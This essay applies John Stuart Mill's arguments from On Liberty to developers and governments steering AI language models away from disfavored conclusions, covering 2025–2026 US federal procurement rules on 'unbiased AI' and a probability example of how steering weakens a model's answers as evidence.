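# Mill's Fallibility Argument and Training AI Systems to Avoid Disfavored Conclusions

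## What steering a model means and what the US federal rules require

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that anyone who silences an opinion assumes they cannot be mistaken, and that a belief nobody may contest decays into dead dogma, even when it is true. Mill had speakers and printers in mind, but many people now put their questions to large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a prompt. The companies that build LLMs can train them to avoid particular conclusions, and a government can demand or forbid such training, through regulation or as a large customer. The question is whether steering a model away from a conclusion makes a society worse at finding out what is true.

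Executive Order 14319, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), gives the example of an AI model that advised against ever "misgendering" another person (referring to them by a gender they do not identify with), even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The order names neither the model nor the company behind it. Suppose the company had trained the model never to conclude that misgendering someone could be justified. The training would have spared some people an insult, but it would also have removed one side of an argument, and in this extreme case surely the stronger side, from every conversation the model had on the subject. Users could not have told from the answers that it had been removed.

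### How a developer steers a model

The executive order defines an LLM as a model trained on "vast, diverse datasets" that can reply to prompts in natural language. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to the department's contracting officers, adds that an LLM writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one.

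Developers build such a model in stages. During pre-training, it learns to predict text from a very large collection. The resulting base model will continue almost any passage plausibly but has no settled manner of answering questions. Developers then shape how it answers through post-training, which uses example answers, ratings of the model's answers, or written principles. A company that deploys the finished model usually adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message and that the user often cannot see. Filters may also block some requests or outputs.

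Steering means any deliberate choice in data, training, instructions or filters that makes a model less likely to state a given conclusion. The term is neutral and covers both removing a quack medical site from the training data and instructing a model not to discuss a massacre. A disfavored conclusion is one that whoever controls or buys the model doesn't want it to state. It may be true or false, and in hard cases people disagree about which.

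What a user sees depends on how the developer steers the model. On the nuclear question, the developer could have the model refuse to answer, in which case the user at least knows that the model will not discuss the topic. The developer could instead have it assert a fixed answer, as the model in the order's example did, which would look to the user like any other answer. Or the model could present several views without choosing between them, such as that of a philosopher who ranks lives far above courtesy and that of one who allows no exceptions to a duty of respect. The user would then see the arguments, though somebody would still have to decide which views to include. Experiments would have to determine whether any of these methods changes what a model knows or only what it states.

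### The order of July 2025

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on July 23, 2025. Its title uses "woke", a word critics apply to progressive views on race, sex and gender. The opening section describes one group of such views, "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), as among the most destructive. For AI, the order defines DEI broadly. The definition covers suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating how the races and sexes appear in a model's outputs, and discriminating by race or sex. It also covers building in concepts such as critical race theory, unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism.

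Besides the misgendering case, the section gives two examples, both about images. One model changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Pope, Vikings and the American founders. Trump attributed this to training that ranked DEI above accuracy. Another model would not make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for people of other races. The first example is a fixed answer, and the second is a refusal.

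The order applies to what federal agencies buy. Trump wrote that the government "should be hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models" in the private market, but that it has a duty not to buy models that give up truthfulness for an ideological agenda. Agency heads may therefore buy only LLMs whose development follows two "Unbiased AI Principles".

The principle of truth-seeking requires a model to be truthful when a user wants facts or analysis. The model must prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The principle of ideological neutrality requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not slant their responses toward "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless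 the user's prompt calls for those judgments or they are "readily accessible to the end user".

Because of the word "intentionally," that last sentence does not cover a slant that a model picked up from its pre-training text without anyone meaning it to, although the demand for neutral tools, one sentence earlier, has no such limit. The exception covers two situations. A model may give the socialist case against private schools to a user who asks for it, and a developer may, it seems, build a judgment into a model if users can readily find it. Section 4 of the order, which sets the terms for later guidance, supports this reading because it lets vendors meet the transparency part of the neutrality principle by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents. Agencies should avoid demanding model weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) where practicable.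 So the order is stricter with hidden judgments than with declared ones. It is less clear whether the order would allow an openly declared tilt toward DEI, since the ban on manipulating responses in favor of dogmas has no exception.

The order requires every new federal contract for an LLM to include terms that bind the vendor to the two principles. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke those terms and did not fix the breach within a reasonable period, the vendor pays the cost of taking the system out of service. Agencies must add the same terms to existing contracts where practicable. Trump also instructed the officials drafting the guidance to allow for technical limitations, avoid being too prescriptive, let vendors comply in different ways, and make exceptions for national security systems where appropriate. The order contains no test or score for telling a neutral model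 from a slanted one.

### The budget office's guidance

The order gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, 120 days to turn the principles into instructions. OMB's director, Russell Vought, issued them three weeks late, on December 11, 2025, in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, better known as memorandum M-26-04. Federal use of LLMs was growing at the time, according to Lawfare's account of the memo, which cites the Government Accountability Office, the agency that audits federal agencies for Congress.

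Vought's memo repeats both principles word for word, except that it omits "such as DEI" after "ideological dogmas" in the neutrality principle. He gave no reason for the omission, and the order still contains the phrase.

The memo covers any LLM that an agency procures, however the agency plans to deploy or modify it. It exempts national security systems, though Vought encouraged agencies to apply it to them where practicable. It also excludes AI that a contractor happens to use for its own administrative work. Free open-source models are exempt from the formal requirements, but agencies should still check them against the principles before use.

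Most of the memo is about documentation. An agency must get enough information from the vendor to judge whether the model complies, and Vought set out two levels of disclosure. At the minimum level, every solicitation must request an acceptable use policy, which separates appropriate from inappropriate uses; a model, system or data card, which summarizes training, known risks and benchmark scores; guides for end users; and a way to report outputs that violate the principles, which can be as simple as an inbox.

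An agency can choose to request enhanced disclosure when the planned use calls for more assurance, and Vought suggested that models facing the public might need it. The disclosure covers many of the ways to steer a model, including actions during pre-training and post-training that affect how factual the outputs are, system prompts, and the kinds of output that safety filters restrict. The system prompts of particular interest are those governing how the model responds when information is incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation. A vendor may also have to report training done outside the United States, changes made to satisfy a foreign government's regulations, and any system prompts, filters or further training that a reseller has added to the original developer's model.

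The evaluations an agency can request include tests with "prompt pairs" on political topics. A tester sends the model two requests that differ only in their political side, such as a speech for a tax cut and a speech against it, and compares the quality of the replies and the model's willingness to give them. The memo does not specify how large a difference counts as bias. Vought also noted that the relevance of each principle will vary by use, with truth-seeking likely to be more relevant than neutrality for a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents.

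Disclosure is enforceable through a contracting term, materiality. Vought advised agencies to label the relevant requirements "material to eligibility and payment under the contract". If a vendor then refuses to correct an identified failure, the agency has grounds to terminate for default, and the vendor can then face the decommissioning charge in the order. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their procurement policies and give staff a way to report offending outputs. The memo expires in December 2027, two years after its date, unless the director of OMB decides otherwise, while the executive order has no end date.

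### From principles to contract terms

The Energy Department's letter of May 8, 2026 shows how one agency applied the guidance. The letter applies where AI is a predominant function of what the department is buying. For now, it excludes the management and operating contracts under which outside organizations run most of the national laboratories because, the department said, the policy is difficult to apply to research. The department attached a ready-made clause that contractors must pass down to subcontractors at every tier.

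That clause rewrites the neutrality principle. Unless the user has explicitly requested a particular perspective, the system may not "systematically favor or disfavor" one party, ideology or point of view over another. The Energy clause mainly concerns how the system behaves, which an outsider can measure, whereas the order's ban on encoded judgments depends on what a developer intended. The clause is also broader, since it covers viewpoints of every kind and names no dogma. Its truth-seeking half calls for factual and accurate outputs, but the department did not specify which half prevails when a viewpoint conflicts with the evidence.

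Contractors must test for ideological, demographic and viewpoint bias on government-approved test suites, using prompt pairs and ambiguous questions where feasible. They must re-verify compliance every year and give written notice before changing training sources, safety policies or content moderation in ways likely to affect factuality or neutrality. If the government finds material, systematic bias, the contractor must fix it without charging extra. If the contractor misses the deadline, the government can withhold payment for the affected work, suspend parts of the system, record the failure in the contractor's performance record, and finally terminate the contract.

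The General Services Administration (GSA) matters more to the whole market because it negotiates standing contracts that other agencies order from. Its clause, 552.239-7001, went through three versions in 2026, and the neutrality rule changed in each.

GSA posted the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on March 6. It restored the example that Vought had dropped, spelled out as "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion", and left out the order's exception for judgments that users prompt or can readily find. It also addressed steering by refusal. An AI system in government use "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" based on the vendor's discretionary policies, although vendors would not have to retrain a model or alter its weights to comply. In practice, this provision would have applied to refusals that come from a system prompt or a filter,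 but largely not to those trained into the model during post-training. The draft would also have let GSA run automated tests on the model at any time using its own benchmarks, which it would not have to show the contractor.

Contractors objected, mostly to other parts of the draft, such as a ban on foreign AI components and a government license for "any lawful Government purpose". On June 17 GSA published a revision, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), and invited comments until August 3. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), three lawyers at Jenner & Block, compared the drafts in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. They found that the revision dropped the ban on refusals and the broad license, and was stricter only in its unbiased AI provisions. It required contractors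 to ensure compliance, whereas the March draft had required only "commercial efforts" to do so. The revision again dropped the reference to DEI. It would also require the government to reveal its benchmarks, but only when it relied on biased AI as the ground for acting against a contractor.

The June draft also listed ways a contractor might embed a partisan judgment. *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), by the law firm Venable, reports that these included the selection of training data, fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples), the system prompt, and the documents a model retrieves to answer a question. The June draft came closer than any other version of the clause to explicitly prohibiting steering at each of these stages.

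K. Sophie Will, a reporter for the trade site FedScoop, found in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026) that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that still had complaints. The complaints included the "unbiased AI principles" and the possible exclusion of open-source AI. GSA then dropped most of the language. At the end of September, it released the final text as a class deviation, a departure from its own regulations that works as policy until the agency rescinds it or completes a formal rulemaking. The effective date was October 19, 2026.

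The final clause no longer forbids contractors to embed partisan or ideological judgments, according to the text quoted in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Truth-seeking is most of what remains of the two principles. A contractor must make "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the LLM so that it answers factual questions, prioritizes accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty. The table compares the neutrality rule and its sanctions across the three versions.

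| | Draft of March 2026 | Draft of June 2026 | Final text, effective October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort the contractor owes | "commercial efforts" to ensure compliance with both principles | must ensure compliance with both principles | "reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity |
| Dogma named as an example | Diversity, Equity, Inclusion | none | none |
| Ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments | yes | yes, with a list of methods | no |
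| Government's right to suspend use | until the contractor resolves performance issues | until the contractor resolves performance issues | at any time |
| Decommissioning costs after termination for cause | reasonable costs, no cap | cap set by the contracting officer | cap of 25% of the affected order |

The clause still contains some neutrality provisions. The government may run automated assessments of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase from the March draft. *‘Hallelujah’* (2026), Will's survey of reactions, reports that contractors must also, on request, supply documentation and testing methods related to the "unbiased AI principles", even though GSA had cut its list of those principles. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that she did not know exactly what "unsolicited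 ideological content" meant. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, welcomed the cuts. Will pointed out that GSA was limited in what it could cut, because the executive order still requires agencies to buy models that follow the principles. An agency that orders an LLM through a GSA contract therefore presumably has to add its own neutrality terms.

The clause covers chatbots, AI agents and office software in which an LLM is a material feature, if government data goes into the model or comes out of it. The clause overrides a vendor's terms of service and other policies where they conflict with it, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). GSA planned to add it to the Multiple Award Schedule, its largest family of standing contracts, in an update scheduled for November 6. Contractors have seven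 days to report any material change that materially increases bias in a model's outputs or makes them less truthful.

In a memo dated October 20, 2026, a day after the GSA clause took effect, the Pentagon's head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, reminded acquisition leaders across the armed services that compliance with the order and with M-26-04 is mandatory. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes the three templates he attached. On one, the office that needs the AI selects which disclosures to request. Another gives vendors standard instructions on the documents they must submit to demonstrate compliance, and the last provides contract wording. Tenaglia allowed the department's components to adapt the templates to the context and risk of each purchase, so two offices buying the same model may well hold its developer to different terms.

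## Mill's argument that silencing an opinion assumes infallibility

Mill (1806–1873) grew up in London among political reformers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill*, his father, James Mill, was a friend and ally of Jeremy Bentham, the philosopher who judged laws by how much happiness they produce. John continued to judge practices by their results, so his defense of free discussion is mostly an account of what a society loses when it silences someone. Evidence about those losses can strengthen or weaken that defense.

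Chapter 2 of *On Liberty* is Mill's defense of free discussion. Mill assumed that his readers already opposed censorship by tyrants, so he considered a harder case, a government that silences people only when the public wants it to. He denied that even this government has the right. If everyone in the world but one person agreed, he argued, they would be no more justified in silencing that person than he would be in silencing them. Mill's main concern was the audience rather than the speaker. He thought that silencing an opinion robbed everyone who might have heard it, including people not yet born, and that those who disagreed with it lost the most.

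In this chapter, Mill considers three possibilities. The silenced opinion may be true, so people lose the chance to exchange an error for the truth. It may be partly true and contain something the accepted view lacks. Or it may be false and still needed, because people who never hear a belief contested forget its grounds and its meaning. Christopher Macleod, in *Truth, Discussion, and Free Speech in On Liberty II*, takes these cases to cover every possibility and thinks Mill appeals to the value of truth in all of them. Piers Norris Turner points out in *The Arguments of On Liberty* that the main argument does not use Mill's better-known harm principle, that society may coerce people only to prevent harm to others. Some scholars read the chapter differently.

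### The argument step by step

The fallibility argument concerns the possibility that the silenced opinion is true. Mill wrote it as continuous prose, but it can be set out as five premises and a conclusion.

1. Every person, government and age is fallible, so an opinion that an authority silences as false may be true.
2. People correct their mistakes through discussion and experience, and they need discussion to work out what experience shows.
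3. Silencing an opinion removes the discussion through which people could have found out that the authority was mistaken.
4. An authority that has removed this discussion is not entitled to settle the question for everyone else, unless it could not be mistaken.
5. No authority is in that position.

Therefore, no authority may silence an opinion on the ground that it is false.

Mill complained that most people accept the first premise in general but forget it in particular cases. Those who distrust their own judgment tend to rely on "the world", by which they mean their party, church or social class. Mill observed that people come to rely on one of these worlds rather than another by accident. The causes that made a man an Anglican in London would have made him a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking. Whole ages are as fallible as individuals, since each has held opinions that later ages found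 absurd.

Mill's historical examples are of sincere and able people, because the mistakes of foolish censors would prove little. As far as Mill could tell, the court that condemned Socrates for impiety honestly believed him guilty. The Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, perhaps the wisest and gentlest ruler of the ancient world, authorized persecution of the Christians because he thought that Christianity was false and would break up a society already in a poor state. Mill advised anyone tempted to punish opinions to ask first whether he was wiser than Marcus Aurelius.

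The second premise explains why Mill was not a pessimist. He thought that on most difficult subjects ninety-nine people in a hundred cannot judge for themselves, and that the hundredth is only somewhat better. If human opinion is still fairly sensible on the whole, it must be because people can correct their errors. Experience alone won't correct them, because "very few facts are able to tell their own story". If deaths at a hospital fall after it adopts a new treatment, the treatment may work, or the sickest patients may have started going elsewhere. Somebody has to be free to raise the second possibility.

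Most of the weight rests on the fourth premise, which Mill compressed into one sentence: "All silencing of discussion is an assumption of infallibility."

### Why certainty is not infallibility

Mill gave the phrase "assumption of infallibility" a special meaning. He applied it to "the undertaking to decide that question *for others*" without letting them hear the other side, not to feeling sure of a doctrine, however sure one feels. Taken literally, his claim that silencing an opinion assumes infallibility looks false. A censor could admit that he may be wrong, put his confidence at 95 percent, and still ban a book because he considers the risk worth taking.

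On Mill's argument, a doctor who is certain that a remedy is worthless does not assume infallibility when she refuses to prescribe it or writes a book against it. She would assume infallibility if she prevented anyone from reading the remedy's defenders. Similarly, a developer can be entirely confident that the remedy is worthless and train a model to say so and explain why. Mill's charge would apply if the developer also trained the model never to tell users what the defenders say, at least where users have no other way of hearing it.

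Turner (2021), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal symposium on Mill and free speech, says that censors who restrict a topic indefinitely claim to know better than the people who will have to decide about it later. This applies even to the modest censor with 95 percent confidence, who prevents those people from reconsidering the matter even though they may have better evidence. Only someone who could not be wrong could know in advance that those people would have nothing to add. On this reading, the charge is about the censor's authority more than the censor's state of mind, and the length of a restriction matters. A developer that kept a model off a disputed result for six months, while researchers tried to replicate it, would presume much less than one that set no date for a review.

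Mill thought a person's judgment deserves trust when he listens to everything that can be said against him, accepts whatever is sound in it, and works out what is wrong with the rest. Even the Catholic Church, which Mill called the most intolerant of churches, heard a "devil's advocate" before it declared anyone a saint. Someone who has sought out objections this way has a right to think his judgment better than that of people who have not, so Mill was not asking people to be less confident in what they believe.

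Mill thought that the same held for society's best-established beliefs, which have no other safeguard than "a standing invitation to the whole world to prove them unfounded". He wrote that if nobody were permitted to question Newton's physics, people could not be as sure of it as they were. Half a century later, Einstein replaced Newton's theory of gravity, which by then had survived more than two hundred years of testing. It had been right for engineers to rely on the theory in the meantime and for physicists to leave it open to question.

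### Acting on one's best judgment

Mill himself raised the obvious objection. Governments levy bad taxes and fight unjust wars, yet nobody concludes that they should levy no taxes and fight no wars. People have to act on their best judgment, and although they can't be certain, there is, in the words Mill gave to his opponent, "assurance sufficient for the purposes of human life". On this view, a government that forbids the spread of a doctrine it thinks false and dangerous is acting on its judgment, as it does in everything else, and doesn't need to assume it is infallible.

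Mill replied that silencing assumes "very much more". He argued that when people have been free to attack a belief and nobody has refuted it, the lack of a refutation is good evidence that the belief is true. It is no evidence at all if critics were forbidden to try, since they would have been silent whether or not the belief was true. The freedom to contradict an opinion is therefore, in his words, "the very condition which justifies us in assuming its truth".

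On this reply, silencing also differs from other government actions because it makes mistakes harder to correct. When a government levies a bad tax, people can still criticize it and may eventually get it repealed. Banning criticism of the tax adds a second mistake that makes the first hard to find. Mill could thus accept that governments act on fallible judgment all the time and still object to their using it to silence opinions.

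The philosopher C. L. Ten, in a chapter reproduced on The Victorian Web, finds two arguments in these pages that critics tend to treat as one. The first, which he calls the Avoidance of Mistake Argument, is that censors will sometimes suppress a truth. The comparison with taxes is a fair answer to it, because a government can decide that the risk of a mistake is worth taking. The second, the Assumption of Infallibility Argument, is that without free discussion nobody has good grounds for thinking the suppressed opinion false, even if it is false. The comparison with taxes does not answer this argument, because it assumes that the government has a well-grounded judgment, and Mill denied that it could have one without free discussion.

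Mill probably overstated the condition by requiring "complete liberty". If a country outlawed the denial that the Earth is round, a navigator there would still have excellent grounds for believing it, having used the fact on every voyage. The condition is more plausible for beliefs that people hold on the word of others, which is how nearly everyone holds nearly all their beliefs about science, history and politics. A person who can't check a claim relies on the assumption that somebody would have objected if it were false, and that assumption is unreliable where objecting is forbidden. Someone who asks an LLM about an unfamiliar subject is usually in this position.

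### Protecting a belief because it is useful

A government might avoid the argument by claiming that society depends on a certain belief, true or not, and that it protects the belief as it would any other public interest. Mill thought this position was typical of his time, when people were less sure that their opinions were true than that they would not know what to do without them.

Mill gave two answers to the claim that an opinion can be suppressed as harmful without judging it false. First, "the usefulness of an opinion is itself matter of opinion", so whoever declares an opinion harmful needs to be as infallible as whoever declares it false. Second, he held that usefulness cannot be judged apart from truth, because no false belief is really useful. A debate over whether a doctrine is useful would be unfair if one side could argue that it is true and the other could not reply.

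Ten thinks the first answer fails by itself. He imagines someone who wants to say that the members of a certain race are all stupid, at a time when saying so would start riots. A government could forbid the insult and still leave everyone free to dispute whether it would cause riots, so it would not have exempted its own judgment from challenge. Mill would then have to rely on the second answer, that nobody can judge the danger without first settling whether the insult is true. Ten says this is too strong, because the riots would probably happen whether or not the insult is true.

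That seems right for riots, but it is much less convincing where the supposed damage is slow and diffuse, such as a loss of social cohesion. Whether a doctrine will do that sort of damage over fifty years depends heavily on whether it is true, and there is time to argue against it. Marcus Aurelius made this kind of mistake, since he thought Christianity was false and also feared what it would do to Rome.

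Developers can make the same argument. A company might train a model away from a conclusion because it believes the conclusion feeds prejudice, while taking no position on whether the conclusion is true. By Mill's standard, the company has still decided a disputed question about how the conclusion affects people who hear it.

### Stephen's objections

James Fitzjames Stephen was Mill's fiercest Victorian critic. He made his case in *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* (1873), which began as anonymous newspaper articles. Stephen was a lawyer, and later a judge, who had recently spent two and a half years helping to govern India. He had admired *On Liberty* when it came out. Stuart Warner's foreword in Liberty Fund's *Stephen's Critique of Mill's Idea of Liberty* (1993) describes him as a practical sort of utilitarian. He and Mill therefore agreed that results should decide the matter, but they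 disagreed about what the results were.

Stephen objected to having any general rule. He thought of liberty as an instrument, valuable only when it serves the well-being of society, and compared it to a hole in a water pipe, whose proper size depends on what the water is for. He wanted to weigh "the advantages and disadvantages of compulsion and liberty respectively in particular cases". For opinions, this would mean asking whether society gains or loses by permitting each one.

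The problem with deciding case by case is that a censor who silences an opinion stops hearing from its defenders. Mistakes about taxes show up in the accounts, but mistakes about silenced opinions mostly stay hidden, so the censor has very little experience to learn from. This supports a strong presumption against silencing, but not the absolute rule Mill wanted. Stephen could accept such a presumption without giving up much.

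Stephen also made a deeper objection, that it should not matter how people came by the truth so long as they have it. If all men could be made to hold true opinions without too great a cost, he wrote, it would be "the greatest of all intellectual blessings". Ten answers that Mill wanted people to know the truth, which involves understanding the reasons for it, and not merely to have true beliefs. But a defender of the fallibility argument does not need to share this ideal, because the argument is about whether Stephen's condition can be met. Someone has to choose which opinions to instil, and the rest of society can tell whether they chose well only by hearing those opinions contested. Ten concedes that a person who believes he has the truth from an infallible source, such as a revelation, will be unmoved.

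Stephen also denied that freedom of thought leads toward truth, according to Warner's list of his objections. This fits his belief that many men are bad and that a vast majority are indifferent and drift with circumstances. There is no obvious reason why the best-supported opinion should prevail in a debate among such people. In his *Review of Fitzjames Stephen, Liberty, Equality, Fraternity*, the Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick criticized the book's willful paradox and misplaced ingenuity, but he thought Stephen had found the right arguments to use against *On Liberty*.

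### Whether open discussion favors truth

Modern critics have developed this last objection using economic theory. *Speech, Truth, and the Free Market for Ideas* (Goldman and Cox 2009) examines the thesis that people will end up with more true beliefs if only market competition regulates speech. Alvin Goldman, a philosopher who studies how social practices help or hinder knowledge, and James Cox, an economist, conclude that the thesis fails and that people who use economics to support it have misunderstood what competitive markets maximize. In the standard theory, a perfectly competitive market is efficient at giving buyers what they want and will pay for. If they want flattery or gossip, an efficient market will supply it, and true beliefs will be plentiful only if buyers happen to value them. Real markets also fall short of the theory's assumptions. For example, readers often can't tell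 good information from bad even after paying for it.

This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that truth wins by attracting more believers than falsehood, though Mill may not have thought so. The metaphor of a marketplace of ideas, which expresses this view, is usually traced to the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's 1919 dissent in *Abrams v. United States*. Lawyers often group Holmes with Mill, but Irene Ten Cate, in *Speech, Truth, and Freedom*, finds that their defenses of dissent rest on fundamentally different views.

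Rossi (2020), in *In Defense of Mill*, likewise rejects the popular complaint that Mill was too optimistic about good ideas winning, and *On Liberty* supports Rossi's view. Mill called it "idle sentimentality" to suppose that truth has some inherent power to survive the dungeon and the stake. He wrote that the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther, and that the authorities put it down each time. He thought that people are no more zealous for truth than for error, and that enough punishment will usually stop either. The one advantage he claimed for truth is that people tend to rediscover it, so after several suppressions it may reappear when nobody can crush it.

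That passage is about persecution, though, and Goldman and Cox are writing about what happens without it. Mill was more hopeful about that case. He wrote that wrong opinions "gradually yield to fact and argument", provided that people encounter the facts and arguments, and a skeptic could fairly ask for evidence that they do. Blasi (2024), in *Is John Stuart Mill’s On Liberty Obsolete?*, suggests that digital technology may have undermined some of the factual assumptions behind Mill's case by changing how people produce, spread and receive arguments. Turner argues that Mill's case is contingent, and that evidence that free discussion hinders people from learning from one another would have been important to him.

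Still, the fallibility argument assumes less than the market thesis. Open discussion may find the truth slowly and often miss it, but a censor could still do worse, because nobody would correct the censor's errors. To defend silencing, a critic would have to show that some actual authority identifies falsehoods reliably enough to make up for this lack of correction. Goldman and Cox's argument does not show this, because the failure of an unregulated market does not establish that suppression would work better.

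They end by comparing the market with an adversarial system of discourse, like the one courts use. The comparison is helpful because courts tightly regulate what lawyers can say and when, but guarantee each side a hearing. A market doesn't guarantee a hearing to an argument that nobody will pay to hear. So a person can accept that unregulated speech serves truth badly, and want rules for it, without accepting that anyone should silence one side. Mill's praise of the devil's advocate suggests that he would have had some sympathy with such rules.

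### What a steered answer is worth as evidence

Mill distinguished a belief that has survived challenge from one protected from it. He used no numbers, but the distinction can be reconstructed in terms of probability. The reconstruction covers only his point about warrant, meaning how much reason a person has to believe something.

Suppose a user wants to know whether a government job-training program raised its participants' earnings. Her prior probability that it did is 0.5. She asks an LLM that nobody has steered on the subject, and it answers "yes". For claims of this sort, the model answers "yes" with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false.

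Given 200 such claims, half of them true, the model would output "yes" for 80 of the 100 true claims and 30 of the 100 false ones. Since 80 of those 110 claims are true, a "yes" should raise her belief to 80/110, or about 0.73.

The answer changed her probability because it was more likely if the claim was true (0.8) than if it was false (0.3). Dividing the first number by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which is about 2.67. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, she multiplies her prior odds by this ratio. Odds of 1 to 1 become 2.67 to 1, which is again a probability of 0.73. If the ratio were 1, the answer would be equally likely either way, and her odds would not change.

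Now suppose that the developer doesn't want the model to say that the program failed, and has trained it always to affirm that the program worked. The model answers "yes" to all 100 true claims and all 100 false ones. The likelihood ratio is 1, so a "yes" leaves her belief at 0.5. The program may well have worked, but the model would have answered "yes" even if it had failed, just as nobody contradicts a protected belief whether it is true or not.

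The developer may also steer only some of the model's answers. If it overrides a random half of them with "yes", the model affirms 90 of the true claims and 65 of the false ones. A claim that gets a "yes" then has a probability of 90/155, or about 0.58, of being true. The table shows how the answer becomes less informative as the share of overridden answers rises.

| Share of answers overridden with "yes" | Chance of "yes" if the claim is true | Chance of "yes" if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief that a "yes" justifies |
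|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.30 | 2.67 | 0.73 |
| A quarter | 0.85 | 0.48 | 1.79 | 0.64 |
| Half | 0.90 | 0.65 | 1.38 | 0.58 |
| Three quarters | 0.95 | 0.83 | 1.15 | 0.54 |
| All | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

A reader who doesn't know about the steering will put the claim's probability at 0.73 in every row. Although she has reasoned correctly from what she knows about models of this kind, she ends up 15 points too confident when the developer overrides half of the answers and 23 points too confident when it overrides them all. If the developer discloses the steering, she can discount the answer properly, but she still learns less than she would from an unsteered model. An open refusal also avoids overconfidence. If the model refuses regardless of whether the claim is true, the reader's belief stays at 0.5 and she knows she has learned nothing.

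A "no" from the half-steered model would justify lowering her belief to about 0.22, the same as a "no" from the unsteered model, because the developer never changes an answer to make it a "no". But she hears it half as often, for 45 of the 200 claims instead of 90.

Asking a second model would normally help. If two unsteered models make their errors independently and both say "yes", her belief should rise to about 0.88. But if the same customer has required both developers to train their models to always say "yes", the second answer adds no evidence to the first, and her belief stays at 0.5.

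The example assumes that the developer fixes the answer without regard to the truth. A defender of steering could object that developers look into a question before they settle it. Suppose that a developer studies each claim, trains the model to give whichever answer it finds correct, and is right nine times in ten. A "yes" would then justify a belief of 0.9, which is better than the unsteered model could offer. If that figure is right, the calculation gives no reason to object to this kind of steering. Mill would object to the figure itself. The user can't check it by asking the model, because the model will affirm the developer's mistakes as readily as its correct conclusions. She needs other people to have checked those conclusions and been free to publish any errors they found.

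## Mill's argument that unchallenged beliefs become dead dogma

If outside researchers checked the developer's conclusions and confirmed all of them, the fallibility argument would have little force against this developer. Mill thought society could still lose something, because the approved opinion might be only part of the truth or might become dead dogma.

### When opposed opinions share the truth

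Mill thought that when two opinions conflict, each side has part of the truth more often than one side has all of it. Popular opinions on subjects beyond direct observation, he wrote, "are often true, but seldom or never the whole truth". His example was the eighteenth century, when nearly all educated people admired modern science and civilization and Jean-Jacques Rousseau attacked both. Mill judged the admirers closer to the truth, but Rousseau had seen things they missed, such as the worth of a simple life and the demoralizing effect of an artificial society. A censor who banned Rousseau for being more wrong than right would have judged him correctly but still kept those truths from readers.

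Mill thought that healthy politics needs both a party of order and a party of reform, because each keeps the other reasonable. On open political questions, he wanted people to encourage the minority opinion, since it probably represents interests that the majority neglects. The fallibility argument supports only the weaker demand that an authority leave opinions alone.

Mill admitted that free discussion often makes partisans more sectarian, but he hoped it would help "the calmer and more disinterested bystander". Many people who ask an LLM a political question are presumably bystanders in this sense. One might ask whether her city should cap rents. Many economists would say that caps discourage building and maintaining rental housing, while tenants' groups would say that caps let people stay in their homes. A developer could train a model to always make the economists' point and never the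 tenants'. Every statement in its answers might be accurate, so a test of factual accuracy would probably miss the steering.

Developers can also discard disagreement before they have any conclusion in mind. In *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) discuss the annotators who label text as toxic or harmless to train a model. Annotators often disagree, and developers commonly settle these disagreements by majority vote. The outvoted minority may include those who know most about a dialect or a community, and some of the resulting systems have wrongly flagged posts in African American English as toxic. Fazelpour and Fleisher argue that disagreement is valuable on complex factual tasks as well as political ones, but only if it is relevant to the task. Mill, less carefully, thought it always probable that dissenters have "something worth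 hearing to say for themselves", which seems too generous to people who deny that smoking causes cancer.

### How a true belief loses its grounds and its meaning

The dead-dogma argument applies even when the accepted opinion is entirely true. Mill wrote, "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that." Where opinions can reasonably differ, believing something on good grounds means judging that the reasons for it outweigh the reasons against it. Someone who has never met the reasons against it can't have made that judgment. Mill exempted mathematics, where all the argument is on one side. But he thought that in morals, religion and politics, three-quarters of the case for any disputed opinion consists of explaining away whatever seems to favor other opinions.

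A person who has heard only that nuclear power causes far fewer deaths than coal for each unit of energy knows little more than a ranking. To defend the claim, she would have to address the Chernobyl accident, radioactive waste, and the disputed number of cancers that low doses of radiation cause. She would also learn what the claim means, since it compares average deaths and leaves open which technology could have the worse single accident.

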